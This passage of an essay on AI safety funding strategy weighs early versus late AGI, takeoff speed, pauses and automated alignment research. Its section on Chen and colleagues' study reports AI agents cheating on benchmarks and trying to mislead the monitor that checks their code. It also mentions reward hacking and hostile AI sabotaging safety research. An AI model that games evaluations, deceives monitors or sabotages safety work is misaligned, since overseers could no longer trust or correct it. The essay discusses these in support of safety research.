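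Garfinkel's categories also show a weakness in the S-shaped curve. A 20% chance of success in the early case could mean that every plausible early takeoff is difficult but winnable, or it could be an average across very different situations. Suppose 15% of early takeoffs are safe whatever anyone does, 75% are hopeless, and the remaining 10% could go either way, with even odds. The overall chance of success is still 20%, but extra work matters in only a tenth of these takeoffs, so with the same k its marginal return is 0.025 instead of 0.16. If extra work could affect the outcome of every later takeoff, the early case would lose its advantage of more than six to one. Forecasts of the chance of catastrophe almost never separate these possibilities, so they are a poor guide to how much research can achieve.

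It may be more useful to ask what protection a scenario would require. Garfinkel discusses better knowledge of which systems are dangerous, better defences such as monitoring and reliable shutdown, and constraints such as licences and international limits on the spread of AI chips. He thinks people should focus on worlds where the necessary protection is demanding but plausible.

Whether a scenario is hopeless can depend on when takeoff arrives. If reliable monitoring and a government order to stop would be enough for safety, an early and fast takeoff in 2028 could be a tightrope scenario, since people might have both ready by then. If safety requires a treaty with inspections of every large data centre, the same takeoff is probably hopeless, but one in 2045 may not be. A funder preparing for 2028 should therefore favour protections that could be in use by then, and leave the treaty for later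 scenarios.

Planning around winnable cases can turn into wishful thinking. In MIRI's dialogue, an investor suggests assuming that the security expert is wrong, since the investor can't win if the expert is right. The expert answers that a person might get away with this once in a lifetime, but that someone who keeps making unlikely assumptions will soon be planning for an imaginary world. A funder might assume that the takeoff will last at least a year, that the leading company will give outsiders access, and that the government will intervene. If these assumptions are independent and each has a 30% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is less than 3%.

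Ladish argues that it is reasonable to work on something that must go right for humanity to survive, even if the other necessary steps are unlikely to succeed, but much less reasonable to pick a scheme that probably won't work and assume that it will. By that standard, a team could sensibly build monitoring tools for a takeoff in 2028 even if it doubts that companies will use them properly, provided it counts that doubt when estimating their value.

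The most winnable scenarios may also lie between the extremes of takeoff speed. Another reader of the 2014 essay commented that takeoffs lasting months or less were too improbable to be the main focus, and that the best target might be one lasting a few years. The S-shaped curve gives a separate reason to consider this. A three-week takeoff may leave no time to use any protection, while a twenty-year one may attract enough work without the funder's help. In a two-year takeoff, people would have time to use what earlier researchers had prepared, but perhaps not to develop it from scratch.

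## Do early and fast go together, and can they be made less likely?

In the earlier example of a growing field, ten extra people did 0.9% of all the safety work if takeoff was early and fast, but only 0.002% if it was early and slow. So a funder preparing for early AGI needs to know how likely it is to lead to a fast takeoff.

Suppose 30% of all takeoffs are fast. If speed is unrelated to arrival date, the ten people's average share in early cases is about 0.27%. If 60% of early takeoffs are fast, the average doubles to 0.54%, and if only 10% are, it falls to 0.09%. Early work has more leverage than late work in all three cases, but the highest average is six times the lowest, which could determine whether an unlikely early arrival is worth preparing for.

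### Why an early takeoff might also be fast

AI could speed up its own development by improving AI software, designing better chips, or helping to produce more of them. These feedback loops run at very different speeds. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

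Forethought argues that AI will probably automate the faster loops first. An early takeoff would then depend mainly on software. If AGI still hasn't arrived by 2045, the software loop presumably wasn't enough by itself, and the takeoff is more likely to depend on chip production, which is slower.

Early AGI and a fast takeoff could also have a common cause. If each improvement in AI is easy, AGI arrives sooner, and so do the improvements after it. Suppose AI needs ten more improvements to reach human level and another ten to go far beyond it, and that human-level AI does research five times as fast as people do.

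- If people need 0.3 years for each step, AGI arrives in 3 years and the takeoff lasts about 7 months.
- If people need 2 years for each step, AGI arrives in 20 years and the takeoff lasts 4 years.

AI speeds up research by the same amount in both cases, but the takeoff is fast in one and slow in the other.

This is a reason to expect early and fast takeoff to go together, but it doesn't suggest that postponing AGI would slow the takeoff. If the steps are easy, they will still be easy after a five-year government ban on large training runs. Forethought's arguments also come from a rough research note and have no data behind them, since nobody has observed a takeoff.

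### Why an early takeoff might be slow

OpenAI's leaders have argued nearly the opposite. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that many people there thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum post that quotes him, makes the best case its two authors could find for this view, though neither fully accepts it.

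Part of the case concerns a compute overhang, meaning unused computing power that developers could turn to AI as soon as they had a method that made good use of it. If they find the method late, they can scale it up at once, but if they find it early, there are fewer chips to run it on and they have to build more before they can go much further.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold each year. At that rate, a method that arrives two years later would have about eleven times as much computing power available.

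The post, published by September 2023, also argues that companies could agree on a slow takeoff more easily now than later, because there are only a few leading developers, all of them Western and most publicly concerned about the risks, and their data centres are hard to hide. Later there might be more developers, with less interest in caution. The post acknowledges that fiercer competition could undo this advantage.

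Computing power is also a weaker constraint than it was then. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's existing hardware could run the equivalent of at least a few million top researchers, if AI reached expert level at research without needing more computing power to run than it does today. Leading developers now employ thousands of researchers. The AI workforce would be larger if AGI came two years later, but going from thousands of researchers to millions might be enough for a fast takeoff.

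Early and fast probably do go together. The overhang argument against this is strongest when takeoff has to wait for more chips, but a takeoff in 2028 would be fast mainly if it didn't have to wait.

### Is AI research already accelerating itself?

AI systems do much more of the research than they did two years ago. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's R&D that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early this year to 26% in August. In July, OpenAI said the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months.

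Companies took these measurements of their own products, and they mostly measured activity. Anthropic reports that its engineers merge eight times as much code per day, but that doesn't necessarily mean better models arrive eight times as fast. Chan and colleagues add that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete.

Cunningham, who works at METR, and his colleagues ask whether the acceleration could sustain itself. By this they mean that progress would keep getting faster even if a company stopped adding people and computing power. Their calculation uses algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a company needs less computing power to train a model of a given ability. It works roughly like this:

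1. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, by about 0.065 points.
2. Discoveries get harder to make. Past data suggest that after a 1% gain, researchers need about 1% more effort to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.
3. So progress accelerates by itself only if those 0.065 points bring more than 1% of extra research effort. That works out at about 15% per point.

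Each point so far appears to have brought less extra effort than the threshold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would be 4% per point.

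The threshold is uncertain too. It depends on the return to research, which is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. Chan and colleagues cite higher estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The table shows the results of the same formula for several values.

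| Return to research | Basis | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Research effort grows ninefold a year instead of threefold | 31% |
| 1 | Cunningham and colleagues | 15% |
| 1.2 | Ho and Whitfill's lowest central estimate | 13% |
| 1.9 | Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate | 8% |

With a return of 1.9, the 9% estimate would already be above the threshold. The comparison is rough, because Chan and colleagues define the return for research labour, while Cunningham and colleagues also count the computing power that researchers use. But it shows that the calculation can't rule out self-sustaining acceleration. OpenAI's hundredfold increase is some evidence against such acceleration, since a company whose research effort grows that quickly may be getting less progress from each unit of effort.

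An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose the first eight points multiplied researchers' productivity by 1.2 and the last eight multiplied it by a further 3.3. The total gain is still about fourfold, but the recent gain is 16% per point, just above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues cite this work when they write that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, so their statement isn't independent evidence.

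METR's November finding of faster progress at Anthropic is newer than both papers. It makes a strong feedback loop more likely, but it doesn't show that the acceleration compounds. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that rapid progress can happen without a self-amplifying loop, and that such a loop can begin before anyone sees an acceleration.

### How fast could the software loop go?

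Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, estimates at least a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement. That would remove one obstacle to a fast takeoff, but the difficulty of making new discoveries could still grow faster than AI's ability to make them.

Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation, if Ho and Whitfill's estimates held and nothing else slowed it down. That would meet most definitions of a fast takeoff.

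Several things could hinder such an explosion. If the experiments researchers use to test ideas need more computing power as models grow, the limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone couldn't produce one. In fields such as biology, AI may have to learn from slow, expensive physical tests. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, although companies might avoid this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained.

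The speed of a takeoff depends heavily on how long each round of improvement takes. Suppose the first round takes twelve months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Any number of rounds would then fit into two years. But if no round can take less than three months, ten rounds take three and a half years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time per round rapidly approaches zero. He concludes that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

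One of those models comes from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Real growth would hit some limit first. But a takeoff can be fast without growth becoming infinite, so Ord's result doesn't rule out a fast takeoff.

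The acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks that are easy to check, such as making code run faster. But AI can at most double the speed of code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity. A company could progress quickly for a short time and then stall on work that AI doesn't help with. Its models might also improve greatly at coding and mathematics but much less at messier work. A funder who reads about an acceleration should find out whether it extends beyond easy-to-check tasks before treating it as the start of a takeoff.

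### Preparing for a fast takeoff without causing one

Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised technical researchers to assume a fast takeoff, but thought people choosing a wider strategy would be mistaken to do the same. Strategic decisions can change how likely a fast takeoff is, and anyone who assumes one is coming will ignore this effect.

For example, a foundation could pay for an AI system that automates safety research. Suppose the chance of a fast takeoff is 20%, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 30% in a fast takeoff and 70% in a slow one. The system would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe in a fast takeoff to 40%. But companies could also use it to improve their models, which would raise the chance of a fast takeoff to 30%.

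- Without the system: 20% × 30% + 80% × 70% = 62%
- With the system: 30% × 40% + 70% × 70% = 61%

If the foundation assumes a fast takeoff, the project appears to gain ten percentage points. Once the foundation counts the project's effect on takeoff speed, the project does slightly more harm than good. Because the project is technical, some technical researchers also need to consider how their work affects takeoff speed.

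Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of neuromorphic AGI, which imitates the brain. Safety researchers had argued against building it because people would find it harder to understand and control than a system with a clearer design. That would be a serious drawback in a fast takeoff. But a system that is hard to understand may also have more trouble improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Since Cotton-Barratt and Ord think a slow takeoff is much better, they suggest that people should perhaps prefer the neuromorphic approach.

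They also worried that AI safety researchers' many warnings about recursive self-improvement could encourage developers to try it. In 2026, leading companies say openly that they want to automate AI research, so another warning is unlikely to give them the idea.

A government minister who learns that a rival country could turn a modest lead into a decisive one might support safety rules, or might fund a faster national programme. Chan and colleagues recognise that the prospect could lead rivals to threaten or take pre-emptive action, but they still think governments need to know, because companies hold much of the evidence and officials can't prepare for something they haven't heard of. If that is right, the 2014 warning is now mainly a reason to present the subject carefully, for example by describing the danger of losing control as well as the advantage of being first.

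### Is delay a better investment than preparation?

A funder could also try to delay an early takeoff or slow it down. The growing field starts with 1,000 people and has 1,440 by the third year, who together do 120 person-years of work each month. A delay of a little over three months then would add 400 person-years, as much as the $100 million research programme in the break-even calculation.

If $100 million could reliably buy a delay, the delay would be far more valuable than the programme. Nobody knows whether it could, and the value of a delay depends on when it happens and what it stops.

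Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence with risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, but people go on dying of other causes that superintelligence might have cured. In his basic model, the wait that gives people alive today the longest life expectancy is:

best wait = ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)] / r

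- **p** is the chance that an immediate launch would kill everyone.
- **r** is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance.
- **m₀** is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence, 1 in 40.
- **m₁** is the yearly risk of death after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400.

If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. The results for an initial risk of 20% are:

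| Yearly fall in the risk from AI | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 5% | none |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |

In the model, the optimal wait is longest when safety work progresses at an intermediate rate. Waiting achieves little if progress is slow, and a short wait is enough to complete most of the work if progress is very rapid. The model counts only people alive today. Somebody who also cares about future generations would usually accept a longer delay, because they would consider extinction a far greater loss.

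A later version of Bostrom's model allows the rate of safety progress to change over time. Once a company has a system capable of AGI, researchers can test that system and use it in their work. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for the first weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress later. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for between a few months and a few years once the system exists. He summarizes this approach as moving quickly to reach AGI capability and then slowly toward deployment.

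A late pause of this kind would give researchers some of the warning period that a fast takeoff removes. An early pause would mostly change when the takeoff happens, and could make it faster. Suppose governments ban large training runs for two years while companies keep building data centres. If computing capacity continues to grow 3.3-fold a year, companies will have eleven times as much when the ban ends as when it began. Using all of it for training would add about 16 index points, by Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how ability rises with computing power. That equals the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and the gain could arrive within months instead of over two years.

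Whether an early pause helps depends on how much more useful time is during a takeoff than before it. One reader of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* guessed that a pause might gain six months now and lose three later. That would be worthwhile only if a month during the takeoff were less than twice as valuable as a month today. Another reader thought a month during the takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research, in which case the pause would lose five times as much value as it gained. Both figures are guesses, but they show why an early pause isn't necessarily safer.

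A slowdown that also affects hardware can delay AGI while avoiding much of this overhang, because it reduces the computing power available later. For example, local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to an *Economist* article that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. A pause that came too early could, like a false alarm, make people less willing to pause later. Development could move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programmes if the rules exempted national security. A campaign for a pause could also draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify the race. He doesn't conclude that pauses are always bad, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

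He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any lead is now only a few months. A longer pause would require governments to act or rival companies to agree.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for this by considering limits on how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period, ways to verify that companies and countries are complying, and a means of stopping particular AI research jobs inside a data centre. These measures could all slow a takeoff without setting a date for AGI. Chan and colleagues also warn that a badly designed system could let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

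A foundation can fund some of the work that would make a good pause in AI development possible. Inspectors would need reliable ways to check what a data centre is doing, and officials would need tests that show when a system has become dangerous. Both would have to be ready before a fast takeoff began, and both would also be useful if takeoff came later. A funder who is unsure when takeoff will come therefore has good reason to fund them before funding a campaign to stop AI development now.

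## Is safety research done years ahead still useful when AGI arrives?

Tests and inspection methods developed now will help later only if they suit the systems people end up building. A team could spend 2026 learning to monitor one kind of AI, and AGI could turn out to be another kind.

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) compares work done early with the same work done late. It gives one reason to wait and four reasons to start early.

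### When is an hour of work worth most?

The reason to wait is that it is hard to see what will help with a distant problem, a difficulty known as nearsightedness. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She might later find that AI wasn't the biggest risk, that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, that regulation mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done her work anyway. Her choice may have been sensible at the time, but she could have achieved more by working later, with better information.

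One reason to start early is to set the direction of later work. Suppose a community is training hundreds of specialists in one risk when people with more general skills would be more useful. The sooner somebody notices, the fewer people will train for the wrong careers.

Self-improvement works in a similar way. A degree is worth more at 20 than at 50, because the graduate has more years to use it. Likewise, the earlier an organisation becomes more efficient or less likely to collapse, the longer it benefits.

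The growth of a movement is another reason to start early, as in Cotton-Barratt's second model. Ord thinks an hour spent building a movement early on could very well produce a hundred extra hours later, since new members recruit others. But growth levels off once the most interested people have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

The last reason to start early is serial depth. Some steps have to follow others, like the storeys of a skyscraper, so a long chain of research may need an early start. Ord is least sure about this reason. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

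He concludes that people should do more meta-level work at first (building up people, money, skill and direction) and more object-level research on specific risks later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. He has no data for either figure. If both have the same baseline, which he doesn't specify, an hour of growth work was worth over a hundred hours of direct research.

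Ord still wanted some direct research in 2014, mainly for its effects on growth and direction. It could show whether a risk was credible, make the subject respectable to academics, and give donors something concrete to support.

One reader thought early safety research had been undervalued. People who do interesting research, rather than only talk about it, attract others who want to do research, the reader wrote. The reader also argued that researchers learn things from working on a real problem that they wouldn't learn by planning, and that if AGI arrives later, the movement might break up before then.

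### Why nearsightedness favours early scenarios

When Ord wrote his essay, the median expert in a recent survey gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median among leading AI researchers was 2050. So he was considering research done 25 to 35 years before it would be used. Someone preparing now for AGI to arrive in 2028 is working only about two years ahead.

If safety research loses the same percentage of its value each year and keeps a tenth of it after 25 years, it loses about 9% a year. A result from 2026 would then keep 83% of its value if AGI came in 2028, but only 17% if it came in 2045. This makes it almost five times as relevant to the early case. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who developed a formula in 2015, had a median estimate of 1.5 times.

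A researcher who is unsure what AGI will look like in 2045 can also wait until 2040 to choose a project. So nearsightedness is a reason to do less early research on late scenarios, which makes research on early scenarios look better by comparison.

Early scenarios are neglected, which is a separate reason to favour them. A reader made this point the day after Ord's essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, about a month before Cotton-Barratt and Ord published their own argument about fast takeoffs.

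However, the value of research could hold up for years and then collapse when developers switch to a new kind of system, rather than fall steadily. In a fast takeoff, AI researchers might make several such switches within months. Research on today's language models would then apply to the systems at the start of the takeoff, but possibly not to those at the end. A funder preparing for an early and fast takeoff can't assume that two years will bring only as much technical change as two years at today's pace.

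### Is most safety work worth a tenth as much as later work?

The AI company Conjecture argued in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that safety researchers should avoid advancing AI capabilities. A commenter on the post, apparently Christiano, defends a different view, partly by arguing that time close to a catastrophe is worth more than time now. The commenter estimates that most of the safety community's work is at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to catastrophe.

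The comment adds that the average difference may be smaller than the difference for most projects. Suppose nine projects out of ten keep 5% of their value and the tenth keeps all of it. Most of the projects are worth a twentieth as much as later work, but the average is about a seventh. A funder who could recognise the tenth project in advance would have no reason to delay funding it.

Like Ord's figure, this estimate is a judgement that isn't based on data. The two largely describe the same effect, so multiplying them would count much of that effect twice.

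The implications of the tenfold claim depend on when the catastrophe would happen. Most of this year's work is the less valuable kind if the catastrophe would come in 2045, but work done in 2026 is already close to a catastrophe in 2028. Someone who accepts the claim and takes early AGI seriously therefore has a strong reason to fund research now.

### What happened to safety research from before 2020?

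In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs from human preferences. They showed people pairs of short clips and asked which was better. The programs used no language, but developers later trained chatbots in much the same way, and the method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Training on preferences is still common. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to correct bad behaviour in language models. For power seeking, 95% of the methods the agents proposed trained the model on preferences between answers. Human judges have become less important, since almost all the methods in the study used fixed rules to label the model's own answers.

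So this research was still useful after a large change in technology, but it may not have made much difference. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes Christiano's view that imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, works nearly as well as RLHF. He also thought it was increasingly certain that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway. Ord says this is one way early work can lose its value.

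Conjecture replies that an idea can look inevitable just because it is familiar. Few researchers worked at the cutting edge before ChatGPT, and they were under little commercial pressure. But Conjecture doesn't count the early arrival of RLHF as a success. It worries that making even a small advance in AI capabilities slightly sooner can cause dangerous systems to arrive earlier.

MIRI's mathematical research has had much less influence on how companies train language models. In the 2010s, its researchers studied how an ideal agent should reason about mathematical claims it can't yet prove, how it should decide when others can predict its choices, and how to design one that would accept correction. They hoped to understand such reasoning before anyone built AGI. Developers instead built language models by training large neural networks on text, without specifying how they should reason.

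Chen and colleagues' agents relied on recent work with language models, such as training a model on its own honest answers or editing the part of its internal activity linked to refusing requests. MIRI's mathematics has no obvious role in either, though researchers still use MIRI's term "corrigibility" for an AI's willingness to let people correct it. The mathematics might also prove useful for later systems. Testing it against today's language models is a fair way to judge whether it helps in an early scenario, but not whether it would help in 2045.

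Descriptions of possible failures have also stayed relevant. In 2016, safety researchers imagined a cleaning robot that earns its reward by covering up messes instead of cleaning them. This is reward hacking, where a system exploits the measure of success without doing what people wanted. Reward hacking is one of the ten failures that Chen and colleagues tried to correct, and some of their own agents tried to get higher scores without improving their methods.

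In these three cases, general ideas and descriptions of problems carried over to new systems better than detailed solutions did. But all three are famous, and projects that led nowhere are easier to forget, so these cases probably make early research look better than it was. They are consistent with the tenfold claim, under which most projects lose nearly all their value and a few lose very little.

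### Should the past decade have favoured growth?

In January 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum promoted Ord's essay again and asked readers whether the movement should have invested more in community growth and less in research over the past decade.

One reader leaned towards growth, because the movement lacked the talent and power to deal with big problems and had several times taken people and money away from projects that were helping it grow. The same reader considered the decade a marked success. Another thought it might have been worth investing in growth the way the School for Moral Ambition has. That organisation got Harvard students to consider meaningful careers over highly paid ones. A third said her answer mostly reflected her view that people with short AI timelines had too much influence on the discussion.

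Three comments can't settle the question, which was about the whole movement, not only AI safety. A rough calculation is more useful. Suppose an hour of recruitment brings in people who do one extra hour of safety work a year, and this work grows by 20% a year along with the field.

| Hour of recruitment | Extra hours a year by 2028 | Extra hours a year by 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| In 2014 | 13 | 285 |
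| In 2026 | 1.4 | 32 |

By this estimate, Ord's advice was good in 2014 even if AGI arrives in 2028, because the field would have had fourteen years to grow. In 2026, the same advice is good only for someone preparing for AGI to arrive later than that. The calculation favors growing the field, since it assumes that growth never levels off and that the recruits wouldn't have joined anyway.

Course setting can still help quickly. If a review in early 2027 moved fifty researchers from a project that couldn't be ready by 2028 to one that could, the benefit would come within two years.

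### What if AI does the research later?

Ord couldn't have assumed that AI systems would become safety researchers. If they do most of the safety research, a year of human research in 2026 might save them only a few hours.

Ord has since considered this possibility, in reply to a proposal that AI strategy researchers should leave any work that can wait to later AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will do more than a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and that otherwise nobody will add much. Work that humans do on the question today then loses about half its expected value. If the chance is 90%, it loses about 90%.

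Ord calculates that, under logarithmic returns, a question that AI has a 90% chance of taking over should still get a tenth as much work as an equally important one that AI won't help with. The best project in one area is often more than twice as good as the best in another, so even a 50% chance of AI help doesn't necessarily change what someone should work on.

He also finds it hard to be more than 90% sure that AI will do the work in time. Outsiders might not have access to the best systems. People might need the answer earlier than they expected, perhaps because a new idea takes time to spread. Or AI might become excellent at engineering well before it can do good conceptual work.

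These obstacles are worse in a fast takeoff. If AI has a 90% chance of doing the research in time during a slow takeoff but only a 50% chance during a fast one, human research today keeps only a tenth of its value in the slow case and half in the fast case. The prospect of AI help would then make research aimed at a fast takeoff five times as attractive relative to research aimed at a slow one.

### How well can AI do safety research now?

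Chen and colleagues tested AI agents on ten known failures of language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each failure, they ran the following process with agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8:

1. Four agents survey the existing research. Five others then work in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their code and results.
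2. Each of the five proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor checks the code and rejects methods that use test data or copy a stronger model.
3. The agent uses its method to train a small language model for about 30 minutes on one high-end chip.
4. A separate evaluator scores the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks. It disqualifies the method if the model has become significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.
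5. The agent posts the result and starts on another method.

The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

share = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Raising a score from 60% to 80% gives a share of one half, because it closes half the gap to 100%. The evaluator takes the geometric mean of the shares across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. An agent therefore can't succeed by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

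The agents improved the models on all ten failures. For each failure, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience, up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

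This comparison is unfair to the humans, who couldn't test their ideas and improve them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods, so some of its lead was probably luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat the two results as directly comparable, and see the agents as a source of promising methods for people to refine.

In 30 new runs, the agents started from a human researcher's idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. Surprisingly, the two groups did about equally well. This suggests that, for problems like these, a funder gains little by paying people to come up with the first idea.

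The agents did depend on earlier human research, though. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on a technique published in 2023. Without the initial survey of the literature, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%, although this compares only one run of each kind. Research that people do now may therefore give AI researchers something to build on later, even if no human returns to it.

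In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, it raised the model's safety score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full safety training. This task is closer to what people would need AI to do in a takeoff, when each generation might have to help make the next one safe. But the early version had already had some safety training, and the score covers only the same ten failures.

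Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a better score through random variation. Others imitated the benchmarks in their training data or tried to mislead the monitor. None of the methods in the main results came from these attempts. The true rate could be higher, because this figure counts only the cheating that the monitors detected. More capable agents might hide it better.

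All of this concerns failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended research, where mistakes can look convincing and nobody has a test that would expose them. Some of that research may be easier to measure than it seems. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. This task is a simplified version of controlling AI more capable than people.

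AI could also be very useful even if it can't do all the research. *Alignment is not solved* accepts that judging which ideas are worth pursuing may be hard to automate, but argues that researchers would get much more done if AI handled all the engineering.

### Would a fast takeoff leave time to use AI researchers?

Before Anthropic's recent acceleration, Cotra estimated that there might be about 12 months between the automation of AI research and uncontrollable superintelligence. She says she would want much longer in an interview summarised in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (Wiblin, 2026). Every leading AI company plans to use AI to make later AI safe, but at the time of the interview none had promised a particular share of its AI workforce to this work.

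That share could matter more than the length of the takeoff. In the earlier example of a growing field, people do 2,200 person-years of safety work before AGI arrives in 2028, and ten extra people do 0.9% of it. Suppose a company can then run AI systems equivalent to a million researchers.

| Length of takeoff | Share of AI researchers working on safety | Person-years of AI safety work | Ten people's share of the total |
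|---|---|---|---|
| Any | none | 0 | 0.9% |
| 3 months | 1% | 2,500 | 0.4% |
| 12 months | 1% | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 10% | 100,000 | 0.02% |

If the first and last rows are equally likely, the ten people's average share is about 0.46%, roughly half what it would be without AI help. As in Ord's example, human research keeps much of its value even when there is a large chance of an enormous amount of AI labour, provided there is also a real chance of getting none.

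Cotra gives several reasons why that might happen. Competition could lead companies to keep nearly all their AI systems working on capabilities. AI could be good at AI research but poor at everything else, including safety, which would leave people with six months' warning and no useful help. And systems hostile to human interests would have a reason to sabotage the safety research.

*AI safety tax dynamics* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) argues that AI will probably automate capabilities research before safety research. Progress in capabilities is easier to measure than progress in safety, and good measurements make automation easier. Safety research may also need a kind of philosophical judgement that capabilities research can mostly do without. Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident in this, and notes that safety research could also move ahead.

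He expects AI to be most dangerous when it is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Roughly human-level AI would find it hard to gain enough power to cause an existential catastrophe, and by the time AI is vastly superhuman, earlier systems will probably have worked out much of how to make it safe. If so, people could use human-level AI for safety research before the most dangerous stage. They might have years for this in a slow takeoff, but only weeks in a fast one.

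Weeks may be enough for the kind of research that Chen and colleagues automated, since each training run takes half an hour. Other failures might appear only when an AI works on a task for days. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure, or about 30 per agent. If each trial took a week, the same search would take 30 weeks, longer than many fast takeoffs. A company could run more agents at once, but later methods built on the results of earlier ones, so extra agents couldn't remove the whole delay. Chen and colleagues worry that such delays will make safety improve more slowly than capabilities.

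Serial depth was the factor Ord felt least sure of in 2014, but it may be the main reason to start early if takeoff is fast. Cotra recommends starting now on things that take a long time however capable AI is, such as stockpiling protective equipment against pandemics and building support for an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. She also wants governments to start using AI sooner, so that regulators can keep up with the companies they regulate.

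For technical research, people can prepare the tests that AI researchers will need. Chen and colleagues' agents had nothing to optimise without a benchmark, and the improvements they made with only one didn't generalise. Rare or newly discovered failures often have no benchmark. A funder preparing for 2028 could pay for several good tests of each serious failure, and for better ways to catch AI researchers that cheat. If people waited until the start of a three-month takeoff to do this work, and it took a month, the AI researchers couldn't start until a third of the takeoff had passed.

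## How fast should funders spend?

Funders have a reason to spend quickly because good tests, like most other preparation for early AGI, have to exist before a takeoff starts. But invested money grows, so if AGI comes late, the money will pay for more work than it would today. Forethought counts this growth in resources among the advantages of longer timelines.

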